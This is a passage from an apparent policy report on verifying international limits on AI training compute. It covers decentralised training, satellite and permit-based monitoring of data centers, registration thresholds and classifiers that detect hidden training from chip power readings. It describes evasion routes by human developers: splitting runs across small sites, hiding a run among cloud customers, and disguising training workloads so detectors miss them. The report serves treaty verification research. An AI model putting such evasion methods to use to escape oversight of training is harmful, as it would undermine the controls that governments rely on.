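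Each site trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. To keep the exchanges short, the project sent only the largest changes, in 2 bits each, and used error feedback to keep track of the rest. This shrank the messages by a factor of more than 146. The chips were computing 94.5% of the time, a higher share than in INTELLECT-1, even though this project's model was seven times larger.

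Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, while K2, with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. It scored lower than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 82.9% and 84.3%). After further training as a chatbot, it was also well behind K2 on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%). The three models differ in their data and training recipes, so these scores can't isolate the effect of dividing the run, but they do rule out a severe penalty at this scale.

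Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, points out in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B was therefore about as good as an open model that was nearly three years old.

Each site also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the equivalent of about 18 H100s. That is large enough that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have required every site to register.

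No run published since then seems to have used more computation. The table leaves out tests inside a single company, and its FLOP figures come from the formula given earlier.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 |
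| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 150,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer stopped training after about two days to save money. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, not a finished model. The run split each copy of the model between 16 single chips and spread the work over five US data centers, reaching about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. 0G, a blockchain project, promotes a training framework for models with 107 billion parameters, but 0G itself contrasts this with Covenant's finished model.

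Pluralis-8B was trained on hardware very different from a data center's. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, and the model's final loss was close to that of a conventional run.

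The network that produced Covenant-72B has since changed its method. TAO Daily reported that its new operators announced in 2026 that they would train a model with 1 trillion parameters. The model they released in August has 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition in which participants separately trained improved versions of the current best model, and each winner became the starting point for everyone else. There were 203 such winners over 70 days.

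Dendrite Holdings reports that this model beats Covenant-72B on most benchmarks. The total computation is unknown. The model did not come from a single divided run, so the result is little evidence of how well DiLoCo scales. But it is a problem for any limit on the size of a run, because a monitor who counted each improvement separately would miss most of the computation behind the final model.

### The gap to 10^26 FLOP

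Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin. A training run would need 21 times as much computation as Covenant-72B's to reach the EU's threshold, and about 210 times as much to reach California's. Grok 4 used roughly 1,000 times as much.

The gap between the largest decentralised and conventional training runs has been closing quickly. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, and concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

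A legal threshold is a much nearer target than the frontier because it stays fixed. If the compute used in training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year, a run would pass 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027, less than two years after Covenant-72B. There has been little sign of that pace since March 2026, but decentralised projects could clearly pass the legal thresholds well before they rival the leading companies.

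Epoch AI mainly doubts whether decentralised training projects can gather enough chips. It estimated from two precedents that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, likewise thinks that decentralised training is improving very quickly but will probably never match the computation of the largest conventional runs.

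These forecasts concern projects that have to attract outside contributors. A government or large company that already controls tens of thousands of chips does not need them. A secret run under central control is limited more by the efficiency it would lose by dividing the work.

### Where the efficiency goes

Time spent waiting for data is the most visible loss in divided training and the easiest to reduce. INTELLECT-1 spent 18% of its time waiting, and Covenant-72B spent less than 6%. Losses in how much the model learns from each operation are harder to reduce.

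Rahman used published experiments to estimate several of the losses in divided training. Replicas drift apart while they train alone, so their updates fit the shared model less well. This wastes about 2% to 10% of the computation in the runs that Rahman modelled. Rahman assumed, mainly from Covenant-72B, that heavily compressing the updates wastes only about 1%.

The largest loss usually comes from averaging many replicas. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error. Two replicas may descend into neighbouring valleys, and the average of their positions may lie on the hill between them. Extra replicas can also contribute only so much, because with a fixed amount of data each replica takes fewer steps, and beyond a certain point a larger batch hardly improves the direction of a step. In Rahman's model, between 15% and 90% of the computation remains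 after this loss, depending on the number of replicas and model size.

Epoch AI made a simpler estimate from Charles and colleagues' results. Going from one replica to eight had about the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as a single site. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tested anything close to that number. Cruz sees diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen replicas.

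Epoch AI's rule suggests that a moderate split requires a fairly modest increase in computation. Dividing the 10^26 FLOP example among ten sites would multiply its computation by about 1.6, raising the total number of H100s needed from about 29,000 to 45,000. Each site would need about 4,500 H100s and 6 megawatts, compared with 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts if an even split caused no losses.

Small sites also limit the model's size, because every DiLoCo site has to hold a complete copy. Any extra computation then has to go into training on more text. If the limit were 72 billion parameters, a run of 10^26 FLOP would process about 230 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train a much better model, with about 900 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. Developers often use somewhat more than 20 tokens per parameter,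 because smaller models are cheaper to run, but rarely as many as 3,000. Rahman adds that no one has yet assembled even tens of trillions of different tokens from the open web.

Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B avoid the memory limit by splitting the model between sites, with a few layers at each. The sites must then exchange activations continually, and ordinary connections can carry these only after heavy compression. Orion-100B cut each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Both systems ran at about two thirds of normal efficiency, and neither has produced a large, fully trained model. Nobody knows yet how much this compression would reduce quality in a much bigger run.

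### What small sites could add up to

Rahman combined these losses in a simulator and found that developers could exceed the existing compute thresholds while keeping their hardware below every proposed registration size. In the simulation, the cost rose from under $2 million at 10^24 FLOP to $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty with the strictest of those registration limits.

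A hundred times more computation costs about 2,400 times as much, mainly because training across very large numbers of small sites is so inefficient. The model would also be worse than the total computation implies. At the upper end, Rahman estimates that it would be only as good as one from a well-designed conventional run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The lower end of the range has much better support than the upper end. Covenant-72B was within a factor of about two of 10^24 FLOP, and it was trained on strangers' hardware over ordinary internet connections. The upper end is far beyond anything anyone has tried. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated by factors of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. A more pessimistic assumption about compression between parts of a split model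 nearly halves the useful computation in one large case.

Other assumptions also favour the evader. Rahman assumes that enough text is available and allows about two years for a run, reasoning that an agreement would slow everyone else's progress. But two years of secret work would give inspectors and informants more chances to expose it than 100 days would. However, methods may improve. Covenant-72B compressed its messages about nine times more than the simulator's original assumption, with little apparent harm.

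### Whether divided training undermines compute limits

Rahman concludes that an enforcement gap already exists and is growing. Kryś and colleagues are also worried, and expect divided runs to become more common among legitimate companies too. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. It says that if regulators rely on training taking place in large data centers, decentralised projects limit the size of the models that the rules can reach.

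The opposing case is mainly about scale and cost. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. It also considers computing power easy to track when it is concentrated in a few large sites, even if they are far apart and linked by dedicated fibre. A developer who spreads the work widely enough to avoid being tracked needs many more chips for the same result. Rahman agrees that this takes more chips, and therefore regards tracking chips as one of the strongest countermeasures.

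Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of compute threshold. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred chips, which can work together over ordinary connections, so the size of a building is already a poor guide to whether such a run is under way. A run of 10^26 FLOP still needs tens of thousands of chips, and dividing it increases that number.

That increase helps a monitor only a little. Under Epoch AI's rule, a tenfold split raises the example run's share of the world's chips at the end of 2025 from about one in 700 to one in 440. Only an extreme split makes a large difference. With 10,000 replicas, the run would need around 170,000 H100s, nearly 1% of the world total. A cheat with access to several medium-sized data centers has little reason to go that far, since Google DeepMind's run across four US regions needed only ordinary links. The most plausible hidden run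 at this scale would therefore use a handful of ordinary data centers, where its operators would have to disguise it as other work.

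## What monitoring a data center shows, and what it leaves open

Facility-level monitoring means observing a data center as a whole. Monitors can photograph it from satellites and aircraft, study its permits and electricity records, require its owner to register it, or send in inspectors with meters. These methods can establish that a site exists and how much computation its hardware could perform. They give much less evidence of what the hardware is computing, or for whom, and hiding a training run in an ordinary data center depends on that lack of evidence.

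### Estimating capacity from outside

Epoch AI's public database shows how much outsiders can learn about AI data centers. It covers 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. Computers and network equipment account for 15.1 gigawatts of this (IT power), and cooling accounts for most of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these sites held about 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so even the size of the share outside the database is very uncertain.

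The team usually hears of a site first from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units, estimates the capacity of each from its type, size and fans, and then calculates:

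IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI uses an equipment overhead of 1.74 for many servers. At that overhead, 100 megawatts of IT power would imply about 57,000 chips drawing 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, which adds further error to any estimate of computing power.

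At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had only less direct reference values, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. However, Epoch AI had adjusted its model using these reference values, so the comparison is not an independent test. More cautiously, Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

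Some errors are much larger. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts using Epoch AI's method, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

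### How small a site outsiders can find

Analysts need images with a resolution of about 50 centimetres to identify a data center's main features, and better than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage is weaker below 100 megawatts.

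Dedicated searches can probably find smaller data centers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chiller plants. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a 12-metre container and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

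The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, but also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

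Pictures of a finished building also show little about the activity inside. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* treats one building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because moving fans left coloured streaks in the image. Thermal images offer more direct evidence. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one at 3.5-metre resolution showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large data center in Texas. That site was mining bitcoin, and the heat from AI chips would look much the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a steady temperature all day can indicate a working data center, but doubts that satellites can distinguish AI sites from others.

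### Permits and electricity records

Documents can provide details that images don't show. In the United States, diesel backup generators need air quality permits, which usually list the number of generators and the power of each. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Permits are less reliable evidence where backup power covers only part of the load, and many governments do not publish them.

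Comparing documents with images can expose false or outdated statements. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. The same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus. The Federation of American Scientists reports that permits allowed only 15.

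Electricity records can reveal a customer whose consumption is high and nearly constant day and night, but many customers fit that description. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Monitors need the utility's cooperation to see the records, which don't include power from a site's own generators.

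### Registers, meters and inspectors

At a registered site, monitors can count the chips directly instead of inferring the number from the cooling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register every cluster above the treaty's limit, with its location, the type and number of chips, and the connections between them. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips and could compare the register with the hardware in the racks.

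An accurate inventory gives an upper limit on how much a site can compute. The 10^26 FLOP example needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so a site with 2,900 could do at most a tenth as much in that time at the same utilisation. The limit becomes less informative as sites grow. A 1-gigawatt campus could do 25 such runs at once, and its inventory would look the same whether it did 25 or none.

Meters can show how much of the hardware is busy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how power reaches 83,000 chips at a 150-megawatt Meta site. Each of the five buildings has 12 main switchboards of about 3 megawatts, which feed smaller panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts. At the site's average power per chip, one panel supplies roughly 110 chips. The power supplies in the racks consistently overstate consumption, so Meta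 corrects their readings with sensors at the panels.

A monitor with access to those sensors could tell which parts of a building were being heavily used, but not what they were being used for. Meta, for example, can use the same cluster to train models or to run finished ones. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to check that a site's declared computations add up to the expected total. This would require a reliable way to estimate how much power a given job should need, which they list as an unsolved research problem.

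### A 40-megawatt run in two settings

The table applies these instruments to the example run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 40 megawatts. In the first case, the run uses rented chips in a 1-gigawatt commercial campus. In the second, its operator divides it among ten small buildings. The figure of 4 megawatts per building excludes the efficiency lost by dividing the run, which would raise the figure to about 6 megawatts.

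| Instrument | 40 MW on a 1 GW campus | 4 MW at each of ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A known campus, with no visible change when the run starts | Small buildings with fairly ordinary cooling |
| Thermal images | A campus in use | At most, a building that gives off steady heat |
| Permits | Generators for the whole campus | A few generators, as at a large hospital |
| Utility records | A change smaller than normal daily variation | A steady load like that of a factory |
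| Register | The owner, the site and its chips | The same, if the site exceeds the threshold |
| Meters and inspectors | Which halls are busy, and how much power they draw | The same, at ten places |

The run would account for 4% of the campus's load at full power. Satellite estimates cannot detect a difference that small, because they can be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, which for a 1-gigawatt campus means a range from about 710 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts. The campus would probably also have room for the run, because Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically consume an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would leave 200 to 400 megawatts unused.

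A monitor who could read the campus's electricity meter would do only slightly better. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructed the electricity demand of a fleet of 155,410 chips over 185 days. Demand varied by an average of 6% within each day. On a 1-gigawatt campus, that would be about 60 megawatts, or 1.5 times what the whole run would draw. The run also might not change the total much, because other customers' jobs would have used the same chips without it.

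If the run were divided among ten buildings, each would draw less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection seems reliable, so a monitor might never learn that the building existed. If the operator instead rented 4 megawatts in each of ten existing data centers, the monitor would know about all ten sites but have no reason to connect them. The fleet in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* drew between 46 and 64 megawatts on average at the beginning and end of the period, and its ordinary daily swing was 3.4 megawatts, nearly as much as the operator would rent at each site.

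### Whether the power pattern of training survives

A data center's total power load might be a poor clue to training even when the load's pattern over time is a good one. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips pause together at every exchange of data. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes the resulting demand as regular dips, short bursts or a square wave. In the model of a shared data center in *Rented Oscillations* (2026), by contrast, customers' questions arrive at the chips independently, so the peaks and troughs of many small jobs cancel out and leave a nearly constant load.

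One large training run could therefore stand out against many small jobs. At the typical ratio of 1.3 between a site's total power and its IT power, about 31 of the 40 megawatts would go to IT equipment. If that equipment used 80% less power during each exchange, the campus's load would dip by about 25 megawatts, or 2.5%. A meter that took several readings a second might detect these dips by their regular timing, even though slower daily changes in load were larger.

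Utility records usually contain averages over much longer periods, so dips lasting a second or less would disappear. Several training runs on one campus would also overlap, each with its own rhythm. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) finds that mixing jobs makes a data center's total load steadier, although sharp changes over minutes remain.

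Data center owners also have a lawful reason to remove the pattern. Rapid swings in power use can destabilize the electricity grid, and some new data centers have failed to get approval because of them. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that turns a sudden 80% drop in power use into a gradual change over tens of seconds. If such equipment becomes common, a smooth load will be normal for training sites, and meters outside the racks will record much less of the pattern.

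The pattern might be easier to see at one of the ten smaller sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a shared data center with 10 megawatts of IT capacity, where consumption peaked at about 7.3 megawatts with every machine in use. One part of the divided run would need about 3 megawatts of IT power, some 40% of that peak. But the simulated tenants were also training and fine-tuning models, as many real tenants do. Even a perfectly clear signal would show only that someone was training a model, which is lawful at most commercial sites. It would not identify the customer or reveal the total FLOP. A monitor needs measurements from the cloud provider to separate one customer's job from another's.

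### Where to set the registration threshold

A registration rule must specify which clusters are large enough to register. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters in a single data center that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Two 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, would require licences at levels in between, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

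The last column of the table shows how much computation a cluster just below each limit could perform in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Power is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Source of the limit | H100s at 16-bit speed | Power | Computation just below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 22 kW | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 140 kW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
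| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| US order of 2023 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 29,000-chip run would have fallen below the American threshold even at a single site. The threshold also applied only to machines in the same data center, so a company could have divided a much larger run among several unreported clusters.

Scher and colleagues' definition is harder to evade. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners have networked them to work on a job together. Low-communication training can run across sites on well under 25 gigabits per second, so a divided run might stay below the bandwidth threshold. The sites would still count as one cluster because they work together, but a monitor would first have to discover that they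 were cooperating. The draft also limits each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which makes it harder to fit a copy of a large model at one site.

Such a low limit would cover many organizations outside the AI industry. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because individuals rarely own that many, but a university department or a small company easily might. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. There could be tens of thousands of registered sites, and inspecting them all would take far more work than monitoring the few hundred largest. The draft treaty would let its technical body order states to move their chips into fewer facilities. That would reduce the number of inspections, but many universities and firms could no longer keep their hardware on site.

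The choice of which clusters to register depends on which training runs an agreement prohibits. If the ban starts at 10^26 FLOP, registering clusters of 1,000 H100s would cover every site in a ten-way split and exempt most small users. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of that size could reach the limit in about a month.

### Why undeclared sites may not be the main problem

A cheat could avoid registers and inspectors by building in secret. This looks difficult for a large run at one site, because construction takes many months, disturbs a wide area of land, and is photographed repeatedly by satellites. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centers are. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide even for someone actively trying to conceal them, though they do not rule it out.

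*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would probably not detect its heat unless the water was shallow and calm. But building it would require large pressure vessels and power cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay such cables. Maintenance would also be difficult, since Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites, or sites disguised as other industry, are more likely than underwater ones.

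The supply of chips also limits how much a cheat could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still more than 30 times what the 10^26 FLOP example needs, so a hidden run of that size remains possible. But the figures suggest that renting tens of thousands of chips would be easier than buying them unnoticed and building a secret data center for them.

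Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless regard hidden sites as the weakest point of an agreement, because they assume that inspectors, cameras and meters would closely watch every chip at a declared site. No commercial cloud is monitored this way today. Until one is, a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP is more likely to escape notice among the customers of a known data center than at a hidden site, since even Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a known center's chips. Their argument is much stronger for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 290 chips drawing 0.4 megawatts would fit in a building that satellites could not single out.

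## What a cloud provider can tell about its customers' jobs

A cloud provider can separate one customer's use of a data center from another's, which an observer outside the building cannot do. The provider assigns chips to each customer, bills for them and runs the network between them. From its records of this activity, it can work out how much computation a customer could have done, but finding out what the computation was for is much harder.

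### What the provider records

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with providers about the data they collect. The table sorts these data from coarse to fine.

| Record | Does the provider normally have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
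| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Depends on the method of checking |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because a customer who wants chips has to order them. The provider can use these records for what Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*, estimating each customer's computation from the number of chips and the rental time. A customer who rents 2,900 H100s for 100 days could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers, even at full speed. That total is the most that any single job could have used. The customer may have used the chips for one training run, for twenty small ones or to answer users' questions.

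More detailed measurements can lower the upper limit. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it has executed and in which number format. These records also help distinguish AI from most scientific computing. Heim and colleagues describe collecting this much detail about a single customer as unusual, and think a provider would have to explain clearly in its terms of service how it collects and uses the data.

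A provider can learn more about a job's purpose from its network traffic. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) list signs that could reveal a large training run. Thousands of chips perform the same operations at once and exchange data in a regular pattern, with little traffic to the outside world. A cluster that serves users sends a steady stream of short messages to many internet addresses, and may be less busy at night. Heim and Egan add that in 2023 customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster around their needs. The provider's engineers may therefore learn a good deal about a large job without inspecting anything.

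### What limits the provider's view

Providers often run a hypervisor, a layer of software underneath the customer's operating system, and can take readings from it. A *bare-metal* rental has no such layer. The customer gets the whole server and runs all of its software, and Heim and colleagues consider readings of chip activity difficult to collect there. The provider still has its billing records, network equipment and power meters.

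Encryption further limits what a provider can see. Recent chips, including the H100, can run a job inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Providers sell this as confidential computing. The same feature might one day help a monitor, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

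Contracts and privacy law also restrict what a provider may do with customer data. Providers promise not to look at it unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law requires it. Rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit the use of personal data for new purposes. International reporting would be harder still, because the European Court of Justice has already struck down two agreements that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if American providers have to report on European customers.

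These records are not independent evidence if the developer is also the cloud provider, as when Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases.

### How well measurements can identify training

*Workload classification* means using measurements to judge whether a job is training, inference (running a finished model) or something else. It can work because inference only makes predictions, while training also calculates and applies changes to the weights.

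Some of the early evidence came from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it could distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would hold for large commercial jobs. Most of these studies used jobs that the researchers ran themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than in a real cloud. An error rate of 5% might also be too high for a provider that has to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

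In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training runs from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including training runs for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. When they tested it on a type of chip left out of its training data, it classified more than 99% of undisguised jobs correctly.

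Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. In each test, they left one family of disguises out of the training data to simulate a regulator facing a new disguise. The classifier detected every multi-chip disguise at least 99.6% of the time. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, against single-chip disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

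These results assume that the readings are genuine. The cloud customer in Rahman and Tajdari's study controls its own programs but not the operating system. A bare-metal customer controls both, so it could report false readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that protected hardware could verify the readings, and that classifiers could also use data from network switches, which belong to the provider in a cloud.

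Another option is to measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used only the current to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

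The study also tested four disguises, each of which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same penalty applied to the 29,000-chip example, the run would need 40,000 to 94,000 chips. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It detected the fourth, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work, 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98%. Light fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model, so this weakness matters less for a ban on large pretraining runs than for a limit on post-training.

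A classifier can also misclassify lawful work of a kind that was not in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The version trained to resist disguises mistook every recording of a model reading its users' prompts for training. The version without that training made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one of the disguised runs completely.

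Kimpson's own method records the work an operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything that looks different, rather than trying to recognise training. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Run continuously for a day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

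The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The recording must also cover everything the operator does. A monitor whose recording covered only one kind of inference was in alarm 99.97% of the time while the chip sat idle. This requirement is a serious obstacle in a commercial cloud, where customers change their software whenever they like and have no duty to declare it. The test model had only 168 million parameters.

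Measuring every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter on a rack or a whole facility. Their method tracks the rhythm of the training steps as it changes speed. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data and raised false alarms in 1% of cases without a large run. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs over a full day, but in small tests, training with that disguise took roughly two to three and a half times as much computation to reach the same result.

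In the simulation, however, the main job accounted for 90% of the power used for AI. To detect a run that draws 4% of a large campus's power, the provider would need a meter on the machines that each customer rents. Low-communication training would probably not remove the rhythm, because the chips at each site still train in regular steps between exchanges. Kimpson and colleagues do not cover training without such steps.

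All the other 2026 tests used real chips, but never more than eight at a time, less than 1/3,000 of the number in the 10^26 FLOP example. A large run may be easier to recognise because its thousands of chips work in sync, but it may also look different in ways that small tests cannot show. Providers run the large jobs needed to settle this, and Heim and colleagues recommend that providers build labelled datasets together.

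### When training looks like inference

Even a perfect classifier could miss part of a reinforcement learning run. A site that only generates attempts at problems is doing inference, so the classifier would correctly label its job as inference, even though the job is part of a training run.

A monitor who counts only the jobs labelled as training could miss most of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 70% of it goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks like inference. The other 9 × 10^22 FLOP looks like training, but it is just below the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model. An agreement has to specify whether the compute used to generate attempts counts towards the limit. If it does, the monitor has to find it among the inference jobs.

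Network traffic can sometimes help a provider distinguish reinforcement learning from a commercial service. A site that takes part in reinforcement learning repeatedly receives new weights and sends the text it generates to one trainer, whereas a commercial service sends its text to many users. But a company that uses a model to summarise its archives also sends the results to a single place, and the methods described earlier have cut the data needed to send new weights about a hundredfold.

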